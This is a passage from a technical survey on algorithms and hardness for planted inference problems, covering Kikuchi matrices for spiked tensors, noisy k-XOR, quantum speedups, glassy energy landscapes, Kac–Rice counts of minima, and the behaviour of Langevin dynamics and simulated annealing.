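Wein and colleagues extended this idea from pairs to groups of ℓ variables. Their main construction assumes that p is even and that the planted vector v consists of signs, up to scaling, so let x = √n v, with entries ±1. For each set S of ℓ indices, the algorithm estimates x_S, the product of the entries of x in S.

The tensor relates pairs of these products. For two sets S and R, x_S x_R is the product over the indices that belong to exactly one of them, because any shared entry appears twice and squares to 1. If there are exactly p such indices, the tensor entry at those indices is a noisy reading of x_S x_R, and multiplying it by an estimate of x_R gives an estimate of x_S. For example, with p = 4 and ℓ = 2, the entry T₁₂₃₄ relates x₁x₂ to x₃x₄.

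The Kikuchi matrix collects these relations. It has a row and a column for every set of ℓ indices. The entry for S and R is the corresponding tensor entry if the sets differ in exactly p indices, and zero otherwise. To see why its top eigenvector reveals v, count the nonzero entries in a row. A partner of S replaces p/2 of its members with outsiders, so there are

d = C(ℓ, p/2) × C(n−ℓ, p/2)

partners, which is of order (nℓ)^(p/2). Each one contributes a signal of λn^(−p/2) towards the correct x_S, so the vector of true products gives the matrix an eigenvalue of about λn^(−p/2)d. The largest eigenvalue of the noise is at most of order √(dℓ log n). The signal is larger when

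λ > n^(p/4) ℓ^(−(p−2)/4) √(log n),

up to a constant. To detect the signal, the algorithm checks whether the top eigenvalue is too large for noise. To recover x, it lets pairs of sets that differ only in i and j vote on the product xᵢxⱼ, and then takes the leading eigenvector of the n × n matrix of votes. Both take time n^(O(ℓ)).

For p = 2 the exponent of ℓ is zero, so more time does not help with matrices. For larger p, more time helps all the way down to the information-theoretic scale, because setting ℓ = n gives n^(p/4) × n^(−(p−2)/4) = √n. This agrees with an exact calculation. If the matrix includes all 2ⁿ subsets, each possible x gives one eigenvector, the list of its products, and the eigenvalue is the score of that x. Finding the top eigenvector then amounts to an exhaustive search.

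For p = 4 and n = 10⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives λ = 10⁴ at ℓ = 1 and 10³ at ℓ = 100, compared with 10² in principle. The smallest matrix for p = 4 has ℓ = 2 and about 5 × 10⁷ rows. At ℓ = 100, the matrix has about 10²⁴² rows, so the tenfold gain in sensitivity is purely theoretical. Setting ℓ = n^δ with 0 < δ < 1 gives a running time of roughly 2^(n^δ), which is faster than exponential search but slower than any polynomial.

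### Does more polynomial time help?

The factor √(log n) affects what polynomial time can achieve. Raising ℓ from 2 to 32 with p = 4 lowers the required λ by a factor of 4, but √(log n) eventually exceeds any constant, so a bound containing it does not establish that an algorithm running in time n³² finds weaker signals than one running in time n². Wein and colleagues conjectured that the factor comes from the proof and that the true requirement is c·n^(p/4), with a constant c that tends to zero as ℓ grows.

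Kothari and Xu (2025) proved this in *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, for both odd and even p and for all ℓ up to some small power of n. The spiked tensor therefore has no sharp constant at which polynomial-time recovery begins, unlike the spiked matrix with random signs. For every fixed c > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm works at c·n^(p/4), just as one finds cliques of size c√n. The power of n has not been improved in either problem.

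The proof was difficult because the Kikuchi matrix has around n^ℓ rows but only about n^p independent random numbers, so its entries are strongly correlated. If they behaved like independent entries, the largest noise eigenvalue would be of order √d, without the extra √ℓ. The required signal would then be n^(p/4)ℓ^(−p/4), which is a constant at ℓ = n. But no method works when the signal is far below √n, so the correlations must matter. For noise made of random signs, Kothari and Xu proved that the extra factor √ℓ is present.

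### A better free energy

AMP's failure on tensors cast doubt on the statistical-physics account of hardness, which had treated the point where AMP fails as the limit for fast algorithms. Wein and colleagues presented their hierarchy as a way to "redeem" that account, because the same physical principle leads to better algorithms when applied to a better approximation to the free energy.

The posterior distribution minimises average energy minus entropy. The Bethe free energy behind belief propagation approximates this quantity using beliefs about only single variables and pairs. In 1951 Ryoichi Kikuchi proposed approximations that use beliefs about larger groups. Wein and colleagues took the second derivatives of such a free energy at the uninformative point, where every belief is uniform. Moving from this point in a direction of negative curvature lowers the free energy and takes the beliefs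 away from a uniform guess. When the groups have at least ℓ + p/2 variables, the Kikuchi matrix is approximately a block of the matrix of second derivatives.

A state can thus be a local minimum for an algorithm that tracks only single variables, but not for one that also tracks groups of them. The barrier between the two minima of the potential φ(m) describes algorithms that keep one estimate per variable, so it doesn't measure how hard the problem is for all algorithms.

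However, the repair replaces the original account's single algorithmic threshold, at the spinodal, with a different threshold for each ℓ, and the free energy alone does not explain why the power of n should stop improving when ℓ is constant. Sum-of-squares algorithms had already reached the same trade-off, so the hierarchy gave a simpler derivation of a known result. Wein and colleagues conjecture that the two hierarchies give the best possible trade-off for many other planted problems. Checking this conjecture would be a stronger test of the approach.

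### Noisy equations

If we write the bits in planted k-XORSAT as ±1, sums become products, and each equation gives the value of one entry of the tensor x^(⊗k), except that the sign is flipped with probability η. Planted k-XORSAT is thus a spiked tensor problem with most entries missing.

An equation that is right only slightly more than half the time carries about (1−2η)² bits of information. The solver therefore needs a number of equations m of order n/(1−2η)² to determine n bits. The Kikuchi trade-off becomes

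m ≈ n^(k/2) / (ℓ^(k/2−1) (1−2η)²)

in time n^(O(ℓ)), which again returns the information-theoretic scale at ℓ = n. With k = 4, n = 10⁴ and a constant noise rate, m falls from 10⁸ at ℓ = 1 to 10⁶ at ℓ = 100, compared with 10⁴ in principle.

For a long time this result applied to detecting the planted string, and recovering it seemed harder. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^{k/2} Threshold* (2025) gave a recovery algorithm with nearly the right dependence on n and ℓ, but its main term grows as (1−2η)^(−11). Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, achieved the exponent −2 for recovery, in time n^(D+O(1)), where D plays the role of ℓ. If 45% of the equations are wrong, this change in exponent reduces the factor from 10¹¹ to 100.

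The algorithm looks for groups of equations in which every variable appears exactly twice. With k = 3, four equations on the variables {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6} and {3,5,6} form such a group. In ±1 form, the product of their right-hand sides does not depend on the hidden string, because each xᵢ appears twice and cancels. In the planted model this leaves the product of four noise signs, which averages (1−2η)⁴, while in the null model the product of the right-hand sides averages zero. One group provides little evidence, so the algorithm sums over a huge number of them. It builds the groups as rings of smaller pieces so that it can count them with the random colouring trick that Kunisky and Mao used for cliques.

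To recover the string, the algorithm uses chains in which two variables, a and b, each appear only once. The product along such a chain is biased towards x_a x_b. Comparing every variable with one fixed variable gives a nearly correct string, and a fresh batch of equations corrects the remaining errors.

Mao's theorem needs D to be a multiple of k and at most 0.1 ln n/ln ln n. Even for k = 3 and D = 3, that requires more than about 10⁶⁵ variables, so the theorem describes scaling and does not predict a program's performance. "Near-optimal" in the title refers to a matching limit for low-degree polynomials. This limit is evidence, but not proof, that other polynomial-time algorithms can do no better, especially since Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the general conjecture that would have extended such limits to all of them.

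### When errors are rare

The scale n^(k/2) applies when the noise rate η stays constant as n grows. If η shrinks instead, other algorithms need fewer equations. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) compares several algorithms that search for a set of L equations whose left-hand sides cancel. The right-hand sides then add up to the sum of the L errors, which is nearly always zero if L is much smaller than 1/η.

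With about n^(k/2) equations, two probably involve the same k variables, by the birthday paradox, so L = 2. With only n + 1 equations, Gaussian elimination always finds a cancelling set, but the set may contain up to n + 1 equations, so η must be well below 1/n. Bangachev's algorithm covers noise rates in between, η = n^(−δ) with δ between 0 and 1. It chooses n^δ of the variables and keeps the equations that have exactly two variables outside this set. Each of these equations gives a graph edge between its two outside variables, and adding the equations around a short cycle cancels all the outside variables. Gaussian elimination then only has to cancel the n^δ chosen variables.

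The method needs slightly more than n^(δ+(k−1)(1−δ)) equations. For k = 5 and η a little below n^(−0.7), it needs about n^1.9, while the birthday method needs about n^2.5. The low-degree calculation predicts that the problem is hard with fewer than about n^2.5 equations at every noise rate, so it is wrong here, as it is for noiseless XORSAT. Bangachev points out that no known heuristic predicts where these low-noise problems become hard.

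### A quantum speedup, and what it is measured against

Quantum computers could run the Kikuchi method faster. Matthew Hastings found this for tensors, and *Quartic quantum speedups for planted inference* (Schmidhuber, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) extended it to noisy k-XOR. The paper's quantum algorithm takes time of about n^(ℓ/4) times a fixed power of n, compared with n^ℓ for the classical method. It needs only about ℓ log₂ n qubits to represent a vector with n^ℓ entries.

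The quantum speedup combines two quadratic speedups. Phase estimation measures an eigenvalue of the Kikuchi matrix. It finds the top eigenvalue with probability equal to the squared overlap between the starting state and the top eigenvector. For a random starting state, this probability is about n^(−ℓ), so finding the top eigenvalue would take about n^ℓ attempts on average. Amplitude amplification, the principle behind Grover's search algorithm, reduces this to about n^(ℓ/2).

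The other quadratic gain comes from a better starting state. The list of right-hand sides is slightly correlated with the planted products, and ℓ/k copies of it have a squared overlap of about n^(−ℓ/2) with the solution. Amplification then needs only n^(ℓ/4) steps. A good starting vector doesn't help the classical method in the same way, because even one multiplication by the Kikuchi matrix takes time of order n^ℓ.

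Schmidhuber and colleagues give an example with k = 4 and 0.25 n² ln n equations, 37.5% of them wrong. Their analysis requires ℓ = 32, so the classical method takes time of about n³² and the quantum method about n¹⁰. They caution that n³² is the running time of one classical method, which they do not conjecture to be the best possible.

*A Classical Quadratic Speedup for Planted kXOR* (Gupta, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a classical algorithm that takes about n^(ℓ/2) time when k is a large constant. The algorithm treats the sets of ℓ variables as vertices of a graph and runs many random walks from the same starting point. By the birthday paradox, about n^(ℓ/2) walks are enough for two to end at the same vertex, and these two walks together give a cancelling set of equations. The quantum advantage for large k is therefore only quadratic. For small k, such as 4, the constants in the paper's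 analysis are too large for the algorithm to help.

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore still lists a quartic speedup for small k and for tensors. The speedup is largest just below the signal strength where polynomial-time methods stop working, and it shrinks towards the information-theoretic threshold. Hastings (2026) proposed a way to further accelerate both the classical and the quantum algorithm in *Accelerating Classical and Quantum Tensor PCA*, but a sharper bound on the noise eigenvalues improved the older methods enough that Hastings can no longer prove a gain.

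Dividing the exponent by four does not change which signals can be recovered in polynomial time. If a signal is so weak that ℓ has to grow with n, n^(ℓ/4) is still superpolynomial. Even with this speedup, Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that solving an instance too hard for classical computers would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ Toffoli gates, which are basic but resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected quantum computer.

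## Is the landscape of the hard phase glassy?

In the hard phase, the potential φ(m) has an uninformative minimum at or near zero overlap. φ reduces an N-dimensional landscape to a function of one number, and physicists believe that this minimum corresponds to an enormous number of separate metastable states in the full landscape. A metastable state is a group of similar configurations that a physical system explores quickly but takes exponentially long to leave.

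Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallise and gets stuck in one of a vast number of disordered arrangements. In the analogy, the planted solution corresponds to the crystal. A search starts among exponentially many disordered states that share almost nothing with x*, and on this account it is overwhelmingly likely to end in one of them. Antenucci and colleagues say a common narrative in physics is that "the properties of the energy landscape control the algorithmic difficulty of the problem". They tested part of this narrative by counting the states.

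### How to count states nobody can list

The complexity Σ is the logarithm of the number of metastable states, divided by the number of variables N. If Σ is 0.01, a system of 10,000 variables has e^100 states, or about 3 × 10^43. The states differ in free energy, so Σ is a function Σ(f) of the free energy per variable, f. A state at f has total posterior weight e^(−Nf).

The counting method, due to Rémi Monasson, takes s copies of the system and couples them just strongly enough to keep them in the same state. A state of weight e^(−Nf) then contributes e^(−sNf), and the partition function of the copies is

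Z_s = Σ_states e^(−sNf) ≈ ∫ df e^(N(Σ(f) − sf)).

For large N, nearly all of the integral comes from the f that maximises Σ(f) − sf. A larger s therefore selects states of lower free energy, and a smaller s selects states that are higher but more numerous. If Φ(s) = −ln Z_s/(sN), the complexity of the selected states is

Σ = s² dΦ/ds.

The number s is called the Parisi parameter, and in the final formulas it need not be a whole number.

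Calculating Φ(s) requires an average over the data, which physicists compute with the replica method. They assume one-step replica symmetry breaking, which means that the overlap between two replicas is q₁ if both are in the same state and a smaller value, q₀, if they are in different states. When q₁ = q₀, there is only one state and the calculation reduces to φ(m). Glassy states can also split into smaller states, and the calculation includes a stability test that shows where this happens.

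### The glassy states of a sparse matrix

Antenucci and colleagues applied this to the spiked matrix with 8% nonzero entries, whose thresholds appear in the section on message passing. The matrix resembles the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the spin glass whose glassy states physicists understand best. Its hard phase also ends at a noise level the replica method can reach, unlike the spiked tensor's.

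The glassy states appear before the hard phase begins. At Δ ≈ 1.041ρ², where φ first develops a minimum at large overlap, the posterior breaks into e^(NΣ) clusters that have zero overlap with each other. The planted solution lies in one of these clusters, which has the same energy and entropy as the rest. At these noise levels, the uninformative minimum of φ is lower than the large-overlap minimum by exactly Σ, only because it represents exponentially many clusters. Σ shrinks as the noise decreases and reaches zero at the information-theoretic threshold, Δ ≈ 1.0295ρ².

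Below that threshold, values of s below 1 still give solutions with positive complexity, so exponentially many glassy states remain. These states have higher free energy than the planted state and little or no overlap with x*. This confirms, as far as a replica calculation can, that the hard phase is glassy.

The glassy states also persist at values of Δ below the hard phase. AMP recovers the signal once Δ falls below 0.9805ρ², but exponentially many glassy states that pass the stability test persist down to about 0.918ρ², and others that fail it persist to about 0.903ρ². Antenucci and colleagues describe the glassiness as extending "slightly" below the algorithmic threshold. The range is narrow in absolute terms but wider than the hard phase, which covers only 0.049ρ².

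AMP gets stuck at a fixed point that corresponds to s = 1, which is not one of these states. Throughout the hard phase, the complexity at s = 1 is negative, which would mean that the expected number of such states is exponentially small. Antenucci and colleagues call these solutions ghost-glassy states. They do not exist in a typical landscape, but they are still fixed points of AMP's equations. AMP begins to succeed at the noise level where the ghost state at s = 1 disappears, and nothing special happens to the real glassy states at that level.

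### An algorithm that takes the states into account

If AMP fails because it treats a glassy landscape as a single state, an algorithm that describes the landscape better might succeed. Survey propagation, which Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced in 2002 for random satisfiability problems, was a good precedent. Belief propagation averages over all solutions, while the messages of survey propagation describe how a variable behaves across clusters of solutions. Survey propagation solved instances that belief propagation could not.

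Antenucci, Krzakala and colleagues derived the equivalent for spiked matrices in *Approximate Survey Propagation for Statistical Inference* (2018). Approximate survey propagation (ASP) runs message passing on s weakly coupled copies of the problem. For each variable, it stores an average, a variance within states and a variance between states. ASP becomes AMP at s = 1, and its state evolution reproduces the equations of one-step replica symmetry breaking.

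ASP does help a student who has the wrong model. In one experiment, the planted vector had 64,000 random signs and the noise variance was 0.6, but the algorithms assumed 0.1. AMP did not converge, and its squared error was typically no better than estimating zero for every entry. ASP with s = 0.01 converged, and its error was close to that of AMP with the correct noise level. In practice, s is difficult to choose. The value that minimised the error was unrelated to the one that describes the equilibrium glass, and the usual methods for learning parameters from data did not find it.

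When the student knows the correct model, the advantage disappears. Antenucci and colleagues solved the equations for the sparse matrix, starting from a tiny overlap, for a range of noise levels and values of s. The error was always smallest at s = 1. No choice of s moved the algorithmic threshold to a higher noise level, so an algorithm that represents the glassy states correctly never did better than one that ignores them.

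They found this surprising because survey propagation had been successful, and wrote that they had no physically intuitive explanation for it. One relevant difference between the two tasks is that a satisfiability solver can stop at any solution in any cluster, so knowing how the clusters are arranged helps. In a planted problem only one state is useful, and knowing about the others gives little indication of where it is.

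Antenucci and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call it strong evidence that the hard phase is impenetrable for some fundamental computational reason. ASP can be rewritten as AMP with a different function in place of the posterior mean g, so it is one of the first-order methods covered by the theorem of Celentano, Montanari and Wu. For a fixed number of steps, that theorem already implies that ASP cannot have a smaller error than AMP. Antenucci and colleagues themselves noted that the outcome could have been expected from an earlier theorem of Deshpande and Montanari on local algorithms. The experiment therefore rules out one natural improvement within a narrow class of algorithms. It gives no information about methods that track pairs or larger groups of variables, which beat AMP on tensors.

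### The Kac–Rice formula

For the spiked tensor, one can count the minima of the energy directly, and part of the count is rigorous. The candidates are unit vectors u, and the energy is minus the score from the previous section, −Σ Tᵢⱼₗuᵢuⱼuₗ for p = 3. Each minimum is a single point, whereas each glassy state above is a group of configurations at temperature 1, so the two complexities are related but not identical.

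In one dimension, a smooth function has a critical point wherever its slope g(x) crosses zero. The integral of |g′(x)| δ(g(x)) over a small interval is 1 if the interval contains such a crossing and 0 if it does not, so integrating over the whole line counts them all. With many variables, the slope becomes a gradient and g′ becomes the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H. Averaging over the noise gives the Kac–Rice formula:

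E[number of critical points] = ∫ du p_u(0) × E[ |det H(u)| given that the gradient at u is zero ],

where p_u(0) is the probability density of a zero gradient at u. To count only minima, one includes only the cases where every eigenvalue of H is positive.

The formula is manageable here because the noise is Gaussian. At any point of the sphere, H is a symmetric Gaussian random matrix plus a multiple of the identity that depends on the energy, plus a rank-one term from the signal. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017), in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, used this to calculate the expected number of critical points with overlap m and score x√(2n). If λ = γ√(2n) with γ fixed, this number grows as e^(nS), where

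S(m, x) = ½ ln(1 − m²) − pγ²m^(2p−2)(1 − m²) − (x − γm^p)² + D(x).

The first term measures how much of the sphere has overlap m with v. The second reflects how unlikely the noise is to cancel the signal's slope, as it must for the gradient to be zero. The third reflects how unlikely the noise is to account for the part of the score that does not come from the signal. D(x) comes mostly from the determinant.

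At zero overlap, S is largest at ½ ln(p−1). For a matrix (p = 2), this is zero because the only critical points are the n eigenvectors and their negatives. The leading pair are minima of the energy, the pair with the smallest eigenvalue are maxima, and the rest are saddles. For p = 3, there are about 2^(n/2) critical points. Most are saddles, and the same calculation restricted to minima gives only about e^(0.013n). At n = 1,000, that means roughly 10^150 critical points and half a million minima, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

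For p of 3 or more, the slope and curvature of the signal term are both zero at m = 0, so the signal does not change the slope or curvature of the landscape at vectors orthogonal to v. The minima there are those of the pure noise, and increasing γ does not move them.

### Bands of minima

The signal does affect the landscape away from zero overlap. Ben Arous and colleagues found that once γ is large enough, all the minima are either close to v or in a band around m = 0 whose width is of order γ^(−1/(p−2)). Outside the band, the signal's curvature turns points that would otherwise be minima into saddles with a direction leading towards v.

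These are expected numbers, which can differ greatly from typical ones. If one data set in a million had a billion minima and the rest had none, the average would be 1,000 and the typical number would be zero. Eliran Subag proved that the average is representative when there is no signal. In *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018) found that adding a signal generally makes the average unrepresentative. They calculated the average of the logarithm of the number, which reflects typical data, by applying the Kac–Rice formula to several critical points at once and continuing the result to zero points with the replica method. The calculation is not a proof, though they expected mathematicians could make it rigorous.

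For p = 3 and small λ, all the minima of the typical landscape lie in one band around zero overlap. At λ ≈ 1.155√n, a single minimum with overlap 0.71 separates from the edge of the band. At λ ≈ 1.206√n, it becomes the deepest minimum, with overlap about 0.80. This value of λ is also the information-theoretic threshold when v is drawn uniformly from the sphere. This minimum is not v itself, which scores about 1.21√n, well below the 1.66√n that the best uninformative candidates achieve by fitting the noise. The minimum matches their score by partly fitting v and partly fitting the noise.

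The band narrows as λ grows further, but it persists as long as λ is a fixed multiple of √n. The most numerous minima are always orthogonal to v.

Ros and colleagues also replaced the signal term while keeping the three-way noise. They subtracted rNmᵏ/k from the energy, where m is the overlap with v, r is the signal strength and N is the number of variables. The spiked tensor is the case k = 3, with r = 3γ.

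| Signal term | Deepest minimum correlates with v | Deepest minimum is isolated | All other minima vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, like a magnetic field | for any r > 0 | above r = 1.22 | at r = 1.22 |
| k = 2, like an added spiked matrix | above r = 0.73 | above r = 1.73 | at r = 2.06 |
| k = 3, the spiked tensor | above r = 2.56 | as soon as it correlates with v | never at finite r |

The signal's effect on vectors orthogonal to v, where nearly all vectors and nearly all minima are, determines when the uninformative minima vanish. The signal gives these vectors a slope towards v when k = 1, a downward curvature when k = 2, and neither when k = 3.

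Numerous minima can also be informative. When the noise is four-way, the signal is three-way, and r is between 2.26 and 3, the deepest minimum lies among exponentially many others that also correlate with v. A search that ended in one of those would give some information about the planted solution. The spiked tensor has no such region, because its informative minimum is isolated from the moment it appears.

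Ros and colleagues compared their counts with those from the older method based on the Parisi parameter, and found that the older method is partly wrong when a signal is present. With k = 2 and four-way noise, it misses marginally stable minima, including some that are the most numerous at their energy. Antenucci and colleagues used the older method, although for a different model and at a different temperature. Their main finding probably still holds, but the exact noise levels at which the glassy states disappear are less certain.

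Later work has mostly refined these tools. *Non-asymptotic Tail Bounds for the Kostlan–Shub–Smale Field* (2026) uses a Kac–Rice analysis to obtain tail bounds for the random function that the noise tensor defines on the sphere (the field in the title). These bounds hold for tensors of finite size, whereas the results above hold only as n grows. A related analysis from 2024 gave an exact test for a planted tensor, and the test does not require knowing the noise level.

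### What a count of minima implies about running time

Ben Arous and colleagues also relate their result to algorithms. A random starting vector has an overlap of about n^(−1/2), so it falls outside the band of uninformative minima only if γ^(−1/(p−2)) is smaller than that. This requires λ to be of order n^((p−1)/2), the same scale at which power iteration and AMP start to work from a random start. They acknowledge that this argument is heuristic, because it needs γ to grow with n, while their theorem holds γ fixed as n grows.

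The same estimate shows that the band does not stop every fast algorithm. Tensor unfolding recovers v from a three-way tensor when λ is about n^(3/4). The band then extends to overlaps of order n^(−1/4), or about 0.1 for n = 10,000, and a random vector's overlap of 0.01 is well inside it. Unfolding still succeeds because it computes an eigenvector of a rearranged tensor and never moves across this landscape. For the sparse matrix, AMP also succeeds at noise levels where exponentially many glassy states remain, so exponentially many bad minima are not enough to make a planted problem hard.

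For algorithms that do move downhill, the number of minima matters, but so do the fraction of starting points that lead to each minimum and the height of the barriers between them. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, defines ruggedness and hardness separately. A landscape is rugged if it has exponentially many minima, and optimisation is hard if it takes exponentially long. Ros expects rugged landscapes to be slow to search, but describes the rare events by which a system escapes from its traps as an open theoretical problem. *Topological complexity of spiked random polynomials and finite-rank spherical integrals* (2023) likewise treats positive complexity only as a possible sign of algorithmic difficulty.

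For the sparse matrix, the counts do not even determine the noise level at which a physical search would begin to succeed. Antenucci and colleagues expected such a search to fall out of equilibrium at every noise level below 1.041ρ², but could not tell which states would then trap it. They found no reason for it to start working at 0.9805ρ², where AMP does.

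## Do glassy states stop algorithms that walk the landscape?

The physical argument for hardness applies most directly to algorithms that move from one configuration to a neighbouring one, which message passing and tensor unfolding do not do. Gamarnik and colleagues argue that metastable states often trap algorithms that move this way, and that a glassy problem probably has no polynomial-time algorithm unless there is some "miraculous algorithmic shortcut".

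Planted problems support only part of this argument. Glassy states stop simulated annealing on planted colourings, but they do so at mean degrees where belief propagation succeeds. On spiked tensors and planted cliques, a walk can fail simply because uninformative configurations vastly outnumber informative ones, whether or not there are local minima. Small changes to the algorithm or its starting point often let a walk match other fast methods, but none has made it succeed in the hard phase in polynomial time.

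### How the algorithms move

The Metropolis algorithm proposes a small random change to the current configuration, such as flipping one spin. It accepts the change if the energy does not rise. If the energy rises by δ, it accepts with probability e^(−βδ), where β is the inverse temperature 1/T. Glauber dynamics is similar but picks a spin at random and redraws it from its Boltzmann distribution given all the other spins. Simulated annealing runs either method while slowly lowering the temperature.

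Gradient descent moves in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. Langevin dynamics adds random kicks to this motion, and the kicks are stronger at higher temperatures.

At a fixed temperature, the random methods eventually visit each configuration with the frequency given by the Boltzmann distribution. The mixing time is how long this takes from the worst starting point. A chain that mixes quickly at the posterior's temperature would solve the planted problem optimally. To succeed, however, a chain only needs to reach configurations that overlap with x*, which can happen long before it mixes.

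### Annealing a planted colouring

In *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) give the clearest case of glassy states stopping a search. They used simulated annealing to look for planted five-colourings of graphs with 100,000 vertices, where the energy is the number of edges whose endpoints share a colour. Each run started from a random colouring at high temperature, and the temperature dropped by 10⁻⁷ after every sweep, in which the program tried to recolour each vertex once.

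Above a mean degree of about 18, annealing found the planted colouring in every run. Below 18, it always ended in a higher-energy state that had no overlap with the planted colouring. Belief propagation succeeds from a mean degree of 16, so between 16 and 18 annealing fails on a problem that another fast algorithm solves.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi explain the value 18 by comparing two temperatures. At high temperature the system is in a disordered state that carries no information about the planted colouring. As the system cools, this state becomes unstable towards the planted colouring at one temperature, and glassy states appear at another. If the instability comes first, the search falls into the planted cluster. Otherwise it enters a glassy state and stays there for an exponentially long time. The two calculated temperatures cross at a mean degree of about 18, in agreement with the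 simulations. Belief propagation avoids the problem because it works directly at temperature zero, where the Nishimori identity holds and glassy states do not affect it.

This explanation is a conjecture, but it also accounts for a misleading result on small graphs. At a mean degree of 17, annealing found the planted colouring on graphs of 1,000 and 10,000 vertices but failed at 100,000, although Krzakala and Zdeborová had earlier reported that it works at every mean degree above 16. On small graphs, the disordered state becomes unstable at a noticeably higher temperature than the large-graph theory predicts, so the search escapes before any glassy states appear.

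To repair the method, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi annealed several copies of the colouring at once and lowered the energy whenever two copies gave a vertex the same colour. The planted cluster contains far more colourings than any single glassy state, so it has more room for several similar copies. At a mean degree of 17, two copies were enough to find the planted colouring on nine graphs out of ten, and more copies found it every time. The calculated threshold for the coupled copies is a mean degree of about 16, the same as for belief propagation.

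Glassy states therefore explain the failure between 16 and 18. The hard phase runs from 13.23 to 16, and coupling the copies does not help there.

### When extra data slow the search down

Langevin dynamics can also do worse than message passing because of glassy states. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018), in *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference*, gave the student two observations of the same hidden vector: a spiked matrix with noise variance Δ₂ and a spiked three-way tensor with noise variance Δ₃. In this model, AMP's overlap changes at each step according to

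m_(t+1) = 1 − 1/(1 + m_t/Δ₂ + m_t²/Δ₃).

When m is small, the tensor term is negligible and the overlap is multiplied by about 1/Δ₂. AMP therefore succeeds whenever Δ₂ is below 1, however noisy the tensor is.

For Langevin dynamics, physicists have exact equations for large systems, which track the overlap with x* and the correlation between the configurations at any two times. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved them numerically with Δ₂ = 0.7 and a starting overlap of 10⁻⁴. When Langevin dynamics reached the solution, it was as accurate as AMP. But as the tensor became less noisy, AMP got faster and Langevin dynamics got much slower. The time it needed appeared to diverge at a finite noise level, so there is a region where AMP works and Langevin dynamics does not. (The equations cover running times that do not grow with the system, and the location of the divergence comes from fitting a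 curve to the numerical solutions.)

A more precise tensor can make the search harder. The posterior's energy divides the tensor term by Δ₃, so the strength of that term's random part is proportional to 1/√Δ₃ and grows as Δ₃ shrinks. This makes the landscape rougher near zero overlap, where the search begins and the tensor's signal is too flat to compensate. A student could avoid this by starting with the matrix alone, whose energy has only two minima on the sphere, and adding the tensor later.

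### Which minima trap a descending search

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and others found in 2019 that gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, can recover the hidden vector in the matrix-tensor model even when the landscape still has exponentially many uninformative minima. To recover the vector, the flow only has to avoid the minima it would otherwise reach.

One example is the model of Ros and colleagues, which has three-way noise and a k = 2 signal of strength r. Without the signal, the curvature at an uninformative minimum with energy −εN ranges from 3ε − 2√3 to 3ε + 2√3, depending on the direction. The shallowest minima have ε ≈ 1.155, so their lowest curvature is zero. The deepest have ε ≈ 1.172 and a lowest curvature of about 0.05.

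The signal reduces the curvature by r in the direction of the hidden vector v. By a standard result on random matrices, this has no effect on the lowest curvature until r exceeds √3 ≈ 1.73. Beyond that, the lowest curvature is

3ε − r − 3/r,

in a direction that leads partly towards v. At r = 1.9 this is −0.015 for the shallowest minima, which have therefore become saddles, and +0.036 for the deepest, which are still minima. The deepest ones survive until r ≈ 2.06, the value at which Ros and colleagues found that all the uninformative minima are gone.

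Gradient flow from a random start comes down from high energy, so it reaches the level of the shallowest minima first. According to the standard theory of this glass, it would slow down there and never reach the deeper minima. For r between 1.73 and 2.06, it should find a way down towards v from that level, so the deeper minima would not stop it. Counting all the minima would therefore overestimate the signal that gradient flow needs.

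### Slow mixing without failure

A Markov chain that mixes slowly can still recover the planted solution. In a spiked matrix, x* and −x* fit the data equally well, so at low temperature the Boltzmann distribution has two separate halves. A chain takes exponentially long to cross between them, but either half gives a correct answer.

Gheissari, Grant and Yu (2026) made this precise in *Mixing times of Langevin dynamics for spiked matrix models* for a hidden vector on the sphere and a strong signal. At low temperatures, the worst-case mixing time is exponential in N, but Langevin dynamics mixes in order log N time from a uniformly random start. The same holds for any starting distribution symmetric with respect to the matrix's top eigenvector, because it already divides the probability equally between the two halves.

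Liu, Mohanty, Raghavendra, Rajaraman and Wu proved in 2024 that Glauber dynamics achieves weak recovery of a planted vector of random signs. They did this without proving that the chain mixes. Each step can only lower the free energy of the chain's distribution, and the total decrease is limited. In polynomial time, the chain must therefore reach a stage where its distribution barely changes. They called such distributions locally stationary and showed that samples from them overlap with the planted vector.

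*Markov Chains Approximate Message Passing* (2025) sharpens this result by giving the exact overlap that Glauber dynamics reaches and showing that recovery begins at Δ = 1, the best possible threshold. Both results assume that Glauber dynamics mixes quickly in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at high temperature, which researchers widely believe but have proved only in part. Without that assumption, the proof requires Δ below about 0.087.

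### The equator of the spiked tensor

For the spiked tensor, the main obstacle is at the starting point. Nearly all unit vectors have an overlap of order 1/√n with the hidden vector v. In *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018) call this region the equator and study how Langevin dynamics leaves it.

Take p = 3 and write s = λ/√n, so that s is of constant order at the information-theoretic threshold. In their scaling, the signal multiplies the Boltzmann weight of a vector with overlap m by e^(nβsm³). The fraction of the sphere with overlap m is about e^(−nm²/2). Leaving out the noise, the total weight at overlap m is therefore

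exp[ n(−m²/2 + βsm³) ].

When m is small, the first term dominates, so the total weight falls as m increases from zero. At its minimum, m = 1/(3βs), the weight is smaller than at m = 0 by a factor of e^(n/(54β²s²)). The search has to cross this barrier, which remains large until s is of order √n, or λ is of order n. Power iteration and AMP also need this scale from a random start. Above it, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that Langevin dynamics and gradient descent from a random start with positive overlap reach an almost perfect overlap in constant time.

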